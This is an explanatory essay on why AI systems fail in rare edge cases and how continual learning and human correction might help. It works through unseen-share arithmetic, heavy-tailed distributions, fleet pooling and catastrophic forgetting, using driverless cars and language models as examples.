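# Continual learning and human-in-the-loop interaction as remedies for AI brittleness in edge cases

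## Brittleness, edge cases and the two remedies

An AI system is brittle when it performs well on familiar inputs but fails suddenly, and often confidently, on inputs that differ from them. These failures tend to occur in edge cases, which are rare situations that the system's training data covered thinly or not at all. Engineers commonly propose two remedies. One is continual learning, in which the system keeps learning from new data after its initial training while retaining its earlier abilities. The other is human-in-the-loop interaction, in which a person answers, corrects or takes over when the system meets something it cannot handle.

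A driverless car trained on recordings of millions of ordinary junctions might stop at red and go at green more reliably than most people. But it might also drive through a green light without slowing when a police officer has stepped into the road with a raised hand to let a funeral procession pass. This is an edge case, because the recordings contained almost no such scenes. If the car were then used in a city where officers direct traffic every rush hour, such scenes would be routine. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use is a distribution shift. Aguilar-Simon (2021), in *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines*, called current machine learning systems brittle because they degrade when conditions differ from those of their training.

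A neural network computes its output from its input and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally fix the weights at release, so the same input produces the same output, apart from some randomness. A driverless car that makes a mistake will therefore make it again in the same situation, as will every other car in the fleet, because they all use the same weights. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

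Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude also have fixed weights during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights, and that what looks like memory of a user is text in a separate database. Developers keep the weights fixed partly for safety. If a model changed with every piece of feedback, hostile users could train it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could erode its original training. Customers also want consistency. IBM's Gabe Goodhart said in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Fixed weights help provide that consistency, though they also cause a model to repeat its mistakes.

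### From expert systems to lifelong learning

People complained about brittleness well before neural networks dominated AI. The expert systems of the 1980s ran on if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. These programs could do very well on cases the rules covered, but when a case fell slightly outside them, the program either stopped or applied a rule that did not fit.

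John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed learning as the cure in his 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness". His classifier systems also consisted of condition-action rules, but the system revised the rules itself. It matched them against messages about the current environment to choose an action, strengthened or weakened each rule according to the results, and made new rules by recombining parts of the strong ones. These new rules might produce a sensible response where no existing rule applied. The MacArthur Foundation's *About John's Work* credits Holland with solving the practical problems of how a system can learn suitable behaviour without a programmer putting it in and how it can test new behaviour without breaking down. The testing problem does not seem fully solved, because it arises again with every modern proposal to let a system change after release.

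Forrest and Mitchell (2016) recount that Holland meant his theories of adaptation to apply to biological, cognitive and social systems as well as to computers. The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) drew on the same analogy with living things in March 2017, when it announced a four-year programme called Lifelong Learning Machines. DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) described machine learning systems as "stymied" by any circumstance that their programming or training had not accounted for. Hava Siegelmann, who ran the programme, argued that nobody can anticipate every surprising situation, and that taking a system out of service to retrain it for each one "is just not scalable". One branch of the research was to build systems that learn while they operate, along with ways to monitor them and limit how far they could adapt. The other was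 to study how organisms learn in this way. According to a DARPA programme slide, current AI has fixed capability once in the field and is "Brittle to change", while a lifelong learner keeps improving.

DARPA was promising machines that could draw general lessons from particular situations, but it conceded in the 2017 announcement that the basic understanding of how they could do this was "still immature".

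AI companies pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers that target particular skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this practice to a large-scale return of the expert systems era of the 1980s, with examples in place of rules. If Millidge is right, some of the progress on benchmarks comes from covering more cases in advance, and it remains unclear what happens in cases that nobody covered.

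### The loop, step by step

The two remedies form one loop, as the car example shows. When the car meets a rare case, such as the officer with the raised hand, it has to detect that the scene is unfamiliar. It very often fails to, since a brittle system can be wrong and confident at once. If it succeeds, it can defer, which means passing the case to a human instead of acting alone. A remote operator looks at the camera picture and tells the car to wait. If the car detects nothing unusual, a safety driver may still intervene by braking. This prevents the accident and flags the moment for study, but it shows only that the car was wrong, so somebody may still have to record what it should have done.

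So far, the human's correction has helped in only one incident. For it to help in later ones, the developer has to turn it into either a change to the weights of the car's model or a note in a memory that the car consults. The developer then has to check the update, because one that makes the car obey police officers might also make it brake for any pedestrian who waves to a friend. Engineers call this a regression, which means that the system mishandles an input it handled correctly before the update. If the update passes, the developer releases the new version, and the process repeats when the car meets another rare case.

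A good result at one step is weak evidence of how well the whole loop works, because losses compound across steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the system notices 80% of rare cases, the human's answer is right 80% of the time, the system learns from the answer 80% of the time, and 80% of the resulting updates pass the check. If those failures are independent, the loop produces a working update for 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of rare cases.

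The two remedies also depend on each other. Continual learning alone doesn't provide the right answer to a case nobody planned for, but a human can. The human will have to keep helping, however, because the system will repeat the same question or mistake unless its weights or notes change.

In periodic retraining, the developer gathers failures over weeks or months, trains a new version offline and releases it. DARPA (2019) called this "a long and arduous process". It is laborious partly because the developer must train on old and new data together, as training on new data alone causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities. However, the developer has time to test the new version before anyone depends on it.

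Online updating removes the pause by changing the weights while the system is working, so a correction at noon could alter behaviour by one o'clock. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, does a limited version of this. A small memory module adjusts its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the large core model stays frozen. Online updating also makes a system harder to check, because a safety test on Monday's weights is weak evidence about Friday's. Stephanie Chan told an audience at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. Chan raised this point in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* about a future with many continual learners in use.

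An external memory stores information without changing the model's weights. The system, or a program around it, records what happened and gives the model the relevant note when a similar case comes up. For language models, this means adding text to the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. As *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes, a model without such a store loses whatever it picked up during a conversation when the conversation ends. Notes are quick to write and easy to delete, but they have to appear at the right moment. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes a memory feature in Claude for bringing irrelevant facts about the user into its answers.

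### The disagreement over continual learning

People disagree publicly about how hard it will be to give large models this ability. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued the pessimistic case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calling continual learning "a huge bottleneck" (Patel, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the podcast's post-production, and he came away thinking that it is hard to get humanlike labour out of these models. A model may do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he cannot coach it over the following months as he would an employee.

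Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the lack of continual learning is serious, according to Transformer. His remark that drew the most notice, made on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is a slightly different problem from Patel's, which is that models don't retain what they learn. Sutskever was talking about how widely a model can apply a lesson once it has learned it, and a system could have either fault without the other.

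Two people at Anthropic, which makes Claude, are more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes both.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he doubts continual learning is strictly needed. He argued that broad training gives a model more skills than any one person has, and that in-context learning, the ability to learn from the text it is given, provides much of what training doesn't. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens (the word fragments that models read) can amount to days of human learning, and he regards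 longer contexts as an engineering problem. He also saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

Amodei's best example was programming, where a model reads the whole codebase and gets in minutes what a new employee takes months to absorb. Patel replied that code is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the job, and few other jobs have one. His reply is strong for edge cases, because in-context learning needs something to read and nobody has written up a situation that nobody has met. Once a human has corrected the system and somebody has recorded the correction, the model can learn from that record in context, as Amodei suggested.

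Patel has since responded to the opposing case in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which was online by June 2026. He grants that if six months of experience could fit into the context window, there might be no need to change the weights, but he doubts that this scales. He also thinks that people compress what they learn, and that compression helps them generalise. His most relevant point about brittleness is that only deployment reveals which mistakes a model makes in real use, and he argues that the companies are throwing that information away.

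By August 2026, Patel had an analogy, given in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*: students who have never touched a saxophone each try it once, one after another, and leave written notes for the next. Patel argues that no set of notes will let the last student play well at the first attempt. This is persuasive for skills that depend on practice. It is less so for a rule like "a police officer's hand overrides a green light", which fits in one line of text, and many corrections to edge cases look more like this kind of rule.

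Some researchers fit neither of the two camps. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks continual learning is both necessary and feasible. He holds that the world is far too complex for any fixed model, so systems must keep updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he has co-founded a company based on this view. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted by Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from continual learning as a by-product.

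The public record in 2026 falls short of Douglas's dated prediction. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* still describes models whose weights do not change after release, and Pathways AI lists insights from rare events among what current agents struggle to absorb. In November 2026 a team from six US universities posted a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Amodei's looser forecast of a year or two runs into early 2028, so it is too soon to judge. Companies may also have unpublished results.

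### Repeat cases and new cases

Much of this argument fails to separate two claims that need different evidence, one about repeat cases and one about new cases. A repeat case is an edge case of a kind that the system has already met and been corrected on, such as another officer with a raised hand, at another junction, in the rain. A new case is of a kind that neither training nor later correction has covered, such as a loose horse on the motorway. In its 2017 announcement, DARPA promised help with new cases, since it described cars applying what they had learned from past accidents and blind spots to circumstances outside their training. Patel's wish for an assistant he can coach is mostly about repeat cases.

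A falling failure count does not show whether a system is handling new cases better or only repeating fewer past failures. Suppose a fleet of cars has 100 failures in a month, 60 of kinds that will recur and 40 one-offs. If new one-offs arrive at the same rate, a perfect correction process that has no effect on new cases would reduce the next month's failures to 40. The operator could truthfully report a 60% drop even though the cars were just as brittle as before in situations they had never met.

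Patel expects diminishing returns from learning on the job. In a passage that readers discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but he doubts that the millionth would see something important that all the others had missed. That holds if there are a limited number of rare situations. If new kinds keep appearing, learning from repeated cases will never catch up with them.

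To show that a system handles repeat cases better after correction, an experimenter should correct it on some failures and then test it on new examples of the same kinds. Success on the original inputs would show only that it had stored the answers. The experimenter must also run the new test on an uncorrected copy for comparison, and rerun the old tests on both copies to detect regressions.

Testing whether corrections help a system handle new kinds of case requires holding back whole kinds. The experimenter corrects the system on police officers, roadworks and flooded streets, tests it on loose horses, and compares it with a copy that had no corrections. The test measures whether the failure rate on first encounters falls as the system receives more corrections on other kinds. Someone has to define the kinds before seeing the results, because a road worker with a stop sign could be counted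 as a repeat of the police officer or as a new kind, whichever makes the system look better. Language models are trained on trillions of words, so it is also hard to be sure that a supposedly new kind was absent from their training data.

A system can also handle a new case without having learned anything about it, if it recognises that the case is unfamiliar and hands it to a person. Evaluating this requires separate evidence on how many new cases the system passes on, how many it gets wrong on its own, how often it asks for help unnecessarily, and whether the person can answer in time.

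## How much a system can gain by learning from rare cases

In the earlier hypothetical example, a fleet of cars has 100 failures in a month, and 60 of them are of kinds that will recur. The real split depends on how many kinds of hard case there are and how unevenly they occur. Those two facts also make it possible to calculate the most a system could gain by learning from experience. The calculation assumes that the system fails on the first case of each kind, a human corrects it, and it handles that kind correctly from then on but learns nothing about any other kind.

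### The share of hard cases still unseen

Let pᵢ be the probability that a hard case is of kind i. Suppose also that cases arrive independently and that these probabilities stay the same. After n cases, the system will fail on the next one if its kind has not come up before. For a particular kind i, this requires the next case to be of kind i, which has probability pᵢ, and all n earlier cases to have been of other kinds, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives the unseen share:

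U(n) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, used this formula to study why large neural networks make fewer errors as they train on more data. His model learner is a table that stores every example with its answer. It returns the stored answer if the same item comes up again and has no answer for an item it hasn't stored.

If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds, each pᵢ is 0.001 and the formula reduces to 0.999ⁿ. The unseen share is about 37% after 1,000 cases and 0.7% after 5,000. Learning works very well here because the number of kinds is finite and the system soon sees nearly all of them.

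Real frequencies are usually less even. In ordinary English text, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. Hutter models such data with a Zipf distribution, ranking the kinds from most to least common and making pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+a). A smaller a gives a heavier tail, meaning that rare kinds make up more of the total.

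The unseen share then shrinks roughly as n^(−a/(1+a)). After n cases, most of the remaining failures come from kinds with a probability of about 1/n, because much more common kinds have almost certainly appeared already and much rarer ones hardly ever appear. Kinds with that probability rank at about n^(1/(1+a)), and there are roughly that many kinds of similar rarity. Each contributes about 1/n, so their combined share is about n^(1/(1+a)) × 1/n = n^(−a/(1+a)). For a = 1 the exponent is −1/2, so a hundredfold increase in cases reduces the unseen share only tenfold.

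The table gives the unseen share for the equal kinds and for two Zipf distributions.

| Hard cases learned from | 1,000 equal kinds | Zipf, a = 1 | Zipf, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 39% |

After 1,000 cases, the a = 1 system is far ahead of the system whose kinds of hard case are equally common, because the most common kind makes up 61% of its hard cases and it learns that kind almost at once. By 5,000 cases, the a = 1 system has fallen behind, so a steep early drop in failures is poor evidence of how a system will do later. With a = 0.1, halving the unseen share takes about 2,000 times as many cases.

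Hutter also shows that if infinitely many kinds have some chance of occurring, the error cannot stay below the order of 1/n permanently. So the very fast decline in the first column is possible only with finitely many kinds. He calls his model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, mainly because real networks generalise, and he doesn't know whether the link between a and the exponent holds outside it. The model fits the problem of rare cases better than it fits neural networks, since the lessons here are also about separate kinds. But it leaves out generalisation, which the new-case claim depends on.

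### Estimating the unseen share from a log

An operator who doesn't know the pᵢ can still estimate the unseen share by counting the kinds that appear exactly once in the log, called singletons, and dividing that count by n. If a log of 1,000 hard cases contains 60 singletons, the chance that the next hard case is of a new kind is about 6%. I. J. Good published this method in 1953, and it grew out of his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing.

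This works because, when n + 1 cases are in random order, each is equally likely to be last. The last case is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once among all n + 1. The probability of a new kind is therefore the expected number of singletons among n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives this identity and explains that the Good-Turing estimate replaces the unknown count for n + 1 cases with the count for the n cases in hand. In the example with 1,000 equally likely kinds, the expected number of singletons after 1,000 cases is about 368, and dividing by 1,000 gives the right answer of 37%.

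The estimate is rough when the log is short. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the number of cases in the log. At 1,000 cases, that is a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, which is small next to a true share of 37% but several times larger than a true share of 0.7%. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) recounts a result by Ohannessian and Dahleh that the error relative to the true share may not vanish in general as the log grows, but does vanish for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The method is thus most dependable when there are many kinds of rare cases, which is when the operator has most reason to worry.

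Predicting further ahead is harder. After logging n cases, the operator can estimate how many new kinds will appear in the next n by taking the number of kinds that appeared once, subtracting the number that appeared twice, adding the number that appeared three times, and so on. For a future t times as long as the past, the k-th term in this sum is multiplied by tᵏ, so small counting errors can become very large when t is above 1. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) says this estimator performs well up to t = 1 but is potentially unstable beyond that. A log of 1,000 cases can therefore support a forecast for the next 1,000, but a forecast for the next 10,000 would need further assumptions about the tail.

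A system may also need more than one example of each kind of case. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to estimate how much of a system's work falls in situations for which it has too little data, whether it has seen few examples or none. If the system needs three examples of each of the 1,000 equally common kinds, it is unprepared for 92% of hard cases after 1,000 cases, compared with 37% if one example is enough. After 5,000 cases, the shares are 12% and 0.7%.

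In driving, one example of a rare case may well be too few to learn from. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* points out that two drivers can take different paths through a complicated junction and both be right. A single recording of a rare situation therefore shows one acceptable response, but not which parts of it matter.

All of these estimates depend on how the operator sorts incidents into kinds. The estimate is 100% if every incident is filed as its own kind, because each kind then appears only once in the log, and zero if everything goes under "unusual object in road". A sensible rule is to group two incidents only if testing shows that a correction for one would have prevented the other.

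### Koopman's heavy tail of surprises

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the usual way of improving a driverless car fails because of this arithmetic. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he asked a NASA workshop to imagine a developer who has tested a car for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, so the test produces about 1,000 surprises, and the developer fixes each one.

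In Koopman's first example there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The test reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In his second example there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The test reveals only 1% of them, and fixing these raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

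The unseen-share formula gives the same answers. With n = 1,000, the share is 0.99^1000, or 0.004%, in the first example and 0.99999^1000, or 99%, in the second. Both developers started with equally dangerous cars and did the same amount of work, but only the first ended up with a much safer car. Counting singletons would have shown them this, because the first log would contain almost none and the second about 990.

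In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the car and fixing the failures that occur. He argued that the car would also need to cope with novelty and detect when it was facing a surprise.

The argument depends on how heavy the tail is. In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, but he has since become more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes and that the industry will probably not solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future. His best evidence is that ordinary things combine in so many ways. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed post of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian, and then go. If a construction worker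 is holding the post, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A training set could include thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs but not this combination.

Koopman agrees that developers don't need to catch every case, and asks whether they can catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk. The answer depends heavily on the shape of the tail. If a system starts with a surprise every million miles and the target is one every 100 million, the unseen share must fall to 1%. This takes about 4.6 billion miles with 1,000 equally common kinds of case and 4.8 billion with the a = 1 tail. If the target is one every billion miles, the equally common kinds take 6.9 billion miles and the a = 1 tail takes about 480 billion. With a = 0.1, even the first target is out of reach, because it would take more than 10²² hard cases.

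A developer facing the a = 1 tail reaches the first target in a few billion miles, which a large fleet could drive. The forum essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* therefore seems to go too far in claiming that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. But the essay is right that much of the value can lie in fixing the last few failures, because a car that needs human rescue on one trip in a hundred still needs a human on every trip.

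### Lessons that spread to neighbouring kinds

So far, each lesson has covered only one kind of case, but the system has fewer separate things to learn if a lesson also covers similar kinds. Suppose the 1,000 equally common kinds fall into 100 groups of ten, and a correction on any member fixes the whole group. After 1,000 cases, the share of kinds the system still can't handle is 0.004% instead of 37%. About 37% of the kinds it can handle have not come up in those cases.

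Generalisation helps less when the tail is heavy. If each lesson covers ten kinds of case of similar frequency in a Zipf distribution, the effect is the same as having ten times as many cases. For a = 1, this divides the unseen share by about three but doesn't change the exponent, so a further tenfold reduction still takes a hundred times as many cases.

To do better than this, the system would have to draw broader lessons as it learns. Hutter considers this possible, noting that a realistic learner would probably group its experiences differently as the data grew, which would change how fast its errors fall.

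*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies an artificial world in which this kind of learning can happen. In its Random Hierarchy Model, a hidden grammar generates each example by expanding a symbol into smaller symbols over several levels. A learner that works out the grammar's rules can classify combinations it has never seen. It needs on the order of v·m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of ways to expand each symbol, and L the number of levels. With 8 symbols, 4 expansions per symbol and 3 levels, that is about 500 examples, while the grammar can generate 131,072 different inputs if each symbol expands into a pair. The learner's curve is S-shaped, with slow progress at first and then rapid improvement. Experiments with deep image-recognition networks confirmed how the turning point scales.

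This is the most hopeful result for new cases, because the learner correctly handles things it has never been corrected on. It is unclear how far rare events follow shared rules. Koopman's stop signs plausibly do, since "a sign in someone's hand is an instruction from that person" covers both school crossings and roadworks. A flooded street and a loose horse are harder to connect, except by a very general rule such as "slow down when unsure". The grammar in the model also stays fixed and has no exceptions that the learner must memorise one by one.

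### Pooling across a fleet

Companies can also get more cases by sharing them. Suppose 1,000 cars each met ten hard cases a year, drawn from 1,000 equally common kinds. After a year, a car that learned only from its own cases would face an unseen share of 99%. If the cars pooled their lessons, they would have learned from 10,000 cases and the share would be under 0.01%. With the a = 1 tail, pooling reduces it from 21% to 0.7%. Human drivers lack this advantage because they cannot copy one another's experience.

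Pooling works only to the extent that the cars face the same kinds of cases. Lessons about local customs in one city could be useless or even harmful in another. Koopman's list includes kitchen chairs that residents use to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green.

A larger fleet also encounters more kinds of rare case. For the a = 1 tail, the expected number of different kinds encountered grows with the square root of the number of cases, from about 43 after 1,000 cases to about 437 after 100,000. Each kind caused a failure for someone the first time it appeared. So the company can truthfully say that its failure rate on hard cases has fallen tenfold, even though the public has seen ten times as many new kinds of failure. This fits Koopman's observation that driving more miles in more cities exposes robotaxis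 to more edge cases.

### A world that keeps producing new kinds

The calculations above also assumed that the kinds of hard case stay the same. In practice, new vehicles, road layouts and habits appear, and old ones die out. Suppose that at the start of every month, 50 of the 1,000 equally common kinds disappear and 50 new ones replace them. If a system stopped learning after 5,000 cases, 0.7% of hard cases would initially be of kinds it had not been trained on. A year later, that share would be 46%.

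A system that kept learning from 1,000 cases a month would do much better. Its unseen share would settle into a cycle, falling from about 8% at the start of each month to 3% at the end. But it would never get back to 0.7%, because new kinds of cases would replace old ones as quickly as the system learned them.

The Good-Turing estimate has a similar weakness. It assumes the next case comes from the same distribution as the logged cases, so if the world has changed, an old log can make an operator overconfident. Using only recent cases avoids this, but the smaller sample makes the estimate noisier.

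### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed have a more general argument for continual learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises it as saying that, for many problems, the world is "multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent". An agent is any system that acts to achieve a goal. Because the agent is so much smaller, it cannot represent the best way to behave and has to rely on approximations.

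Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents, so an agent should keep adjusting its approximation to fit the part of the world it is currently in. His interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that teams of engineers build those simulators and repair them when they turn out to be wrong, so humans are doing the continual learning. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen once the car drove on a real road.

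Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent in a big world cannot store everything, so it has to take in, keep and discard the right information. This contradicts the assumption that a system retains every lesson it learns. Even if updating did not itself cause forgetting, an agent with limited memory would have to discard some lessons to make room for others.

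How much this limit matters again depends on the tail. Suppose the agent can remember 100 kinds of hard cases and chooses the most common ones. With a = 1, the kinds it leaves out make up 0.6% of hard cases, so a small memory is nearly enough. With a = 0.1, they make up 60%, and remembering 10,000 kinds would still leave out 38%. Sutton's advice to adapt to one's surroundings makes good sense when a = 0.1. If the 100 most common kinds in Pittsburgh differ from those in Phoenix, a car that moves between the two cities should change what it remembers.

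The size of the world is a weaker argument for continual learning when memory is plentiful and the world is stable. The system always has more to learn, but the gains from additional cases shrink. With the a = 1 tail, going from 1,000 to 2,000 cases lowers the unseen share from 2.2% to 1.5%, while going from 100,000 to 101,000 lowers it by about a thousandth of a percentage point. If each update risks damaging an old skill, a developer could reasonably stop updating the system at that point.

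The hypothesis also implies less about new cases than it might seem to. Sutton's agent learns about an unfamiliar part of the world after arriving there. This will help if it stays, but it comes too late to prevent the first mistake, which in a driverless car may be a crash.

### The case for continual learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the big world argument to reinforcement learning systems in commercial use. They criticise the usual practice of freezing a system at release and retraining it when it gets worse, which they call "train-then-fix". Their claim covers "measurable deployment", where the system cannot behave optimally but receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. For example, a recommendation system that observes what users click needs to keep learning, whereas a draughts program that plays perfectly does not.

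They give four reasons why such a system will face change. Its own actions alter its surroundings, as when recommendations change what people like. The surroundings also change by themselves, through seasons or worn parts. Its owners may change what they want it to do. And it will meet situations that its training didn't include, including rare and very damaging events that it may have treated as impossible.

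The arithmetic strongly supports the case against freezing a system. It gives weaker support to learning continuously instead of retraining on a schedule, because most of the benefit comes from updating at all. In the example where 50 kinds change every month, the frozen system ends the year with 46% of hard cases unseen, while the learner never goes much above 8%. Over an average month, a system that learned from each case immediately would fail on about 5% of hard cases, compared with about 8% for one that retrained at the start of each month.

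Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn, but object that humans usually decide when and how to do it. They would prefer the system to decide. Their objection is strongest where conditions change faster than engineers can respond. Where a bad update could hurt someone, however, the human decision is also a safety check. They recommend keeping a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, but argue that frozen systems are no safer because they either deteriorate or need human intervention. That is a reason to monitor frozen systems, but self-updating systems may need just as much monitoring.

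Learning from reward also works poorly for the rarest cases. Reward measures how good the chosen action was, so the system has to make a mistake before it can learn from it, and even then it may not know which action was right. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be sparse, delayed or misleading after release, and they limit their claim to deployments with a signal that the developer can trust. A police officer's raised hand, for example, produces no such signal unless a human supplies one.

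### Results from systems that keep updating

Behdin and colleagues describe two commercial systems that have learned this way. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions, train on them and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. The updated system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

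If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The system mainly learned when to withhold a suggestion, which is different from learning the right answer. This also helps in edge cases, because a system that holds back when it is likely to be wrong does less damage.

Lyft introduced the other system in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. It updates its estimates from the results of its matches. The engineers tested it by switching between matching policies in live use and comparing the results. The new system allowed drivers to complete millions more rides a year and brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. The engineers still found it difficult to trust an algorithm that could update itself.

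These good results from real use show that frequent updating can work on a very large scale, but they measure average performance. If one in a million of Cursor Tab's requests were of a rare, troublesome kind, there would be 400 every day. That is plenty to learn from, but fixing every one would raise the overall acceptance rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The published figures would look the same whether the system had fixed those cases or made them worse. They also don't show whether updating every two hours worked better than weekly retraining on the same feedback would have.

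*Wild-Time* (2022), an early test of how models cope with data that change over time, collected seven datasets from different fields in which the data drift naturally. It included a streaming evaluation for methods that learn step by step. Tests of this type sort data by date, not by rarity, and the new cases in a distribution shift can be common. For example, a news classifier might do badly on next year's stories because everyone is writing about a new politician, but after a week of retraining it would have thousands of examples.

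Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on rare cases falls. Suppose rare cases make up 1% of a test, and an update raises accuracy on the other 99% from 90% to 92% but lowers accuracy on the rare ones from 50% to zero. Overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 91.1%. To detect such a loss, the tester would have to score repeat cases and new cases separately.

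## Why new training damages old skills

The calculations in the last section assumed that a system keeps every lesson it learns. Neural networks often lose old lessons when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when a network has room for both.

### Forgetting in a network with two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Both weights start at 1, so the network's old skill is correctly giving 2 for the input (1, 1). For the input (1, 0), the network gives 1, and a human then corrects the answer to 0.

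Training uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For the new example, x₂ is 0, so the squared error is w₁², and each step shrinks w₁ without changing w₂. If a step removes a tenth of w₁, the answer to (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, and eventually to almost 0. But the answer to (1, 1) also depends on w₁, so it falls from 2 to 1.9, then 1.81, and eventually to almost 1, and the network loses the old skill as it learns the correction.

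The model could have learned both examples, because the weights (0, 2) give the right answer to each input. This requires raising w₂ from 1 to 2, which training on the new example alone doesn't do. If training also included the old example, the answer to (1, 1) would be too low as soon as w₁ fell, and correcting it would raise both weights. Alternating between the two examples leads to (0, 2), which is why developers often mix old data into new training, a method called replay.

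*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a model made of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. Training on new data alone reduces the old curve's share to zero, although the model can represent both. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also cites earlier theory in which a classifier forgets even though one setting of its weights could handle all the tasks.

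The damage in the two-weight network comes from overlap, since both inputs use w₁. If the new lesson were instead that (1, −1) should give 2, training would move the weights to (2, 0), and (1, 1) would still give 2. In a large network, each input uses many weights, so most lessons overlap to some extent. Overlap also lets a lesson spread to similar cases. Hutter's table stores every answer separately, so it forgets nothing, but it also can't generalise.

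Researchers call this tension the stability-plasticity trade-off. A plastic system learns new things easily, and a stable one keeps what it has learned. Suppose the developer of the two-weight network penalises movement away from the starting weights as heavily as error on the new example. Then w₁ stops at 0.5. The network answers 0.5 where it should answer 0, and 1.5 where it should answer 2, so it has half learned the new skill and half lost the old one. With a heavier penalty, it would keep more of the old skill and learn less of the new one. The network is still capable of holding both skills, because the weights (0, 2) get both answers exactly right.

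### The first demonstrations

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 additions involving the number one, such as 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. After one round of training on 17 additions involving the number two, the network could no longer answer the first set. Its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 also got much worse, even though those problems were in both sets.

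In a second experiment, their network learned a list of paired items and then a second list that paired the same cues with new items. People can practise the second list and still remember about half of the first, but after equivalent practice the network remembered almost nothing of it. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding units, changing the size of the training steps and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

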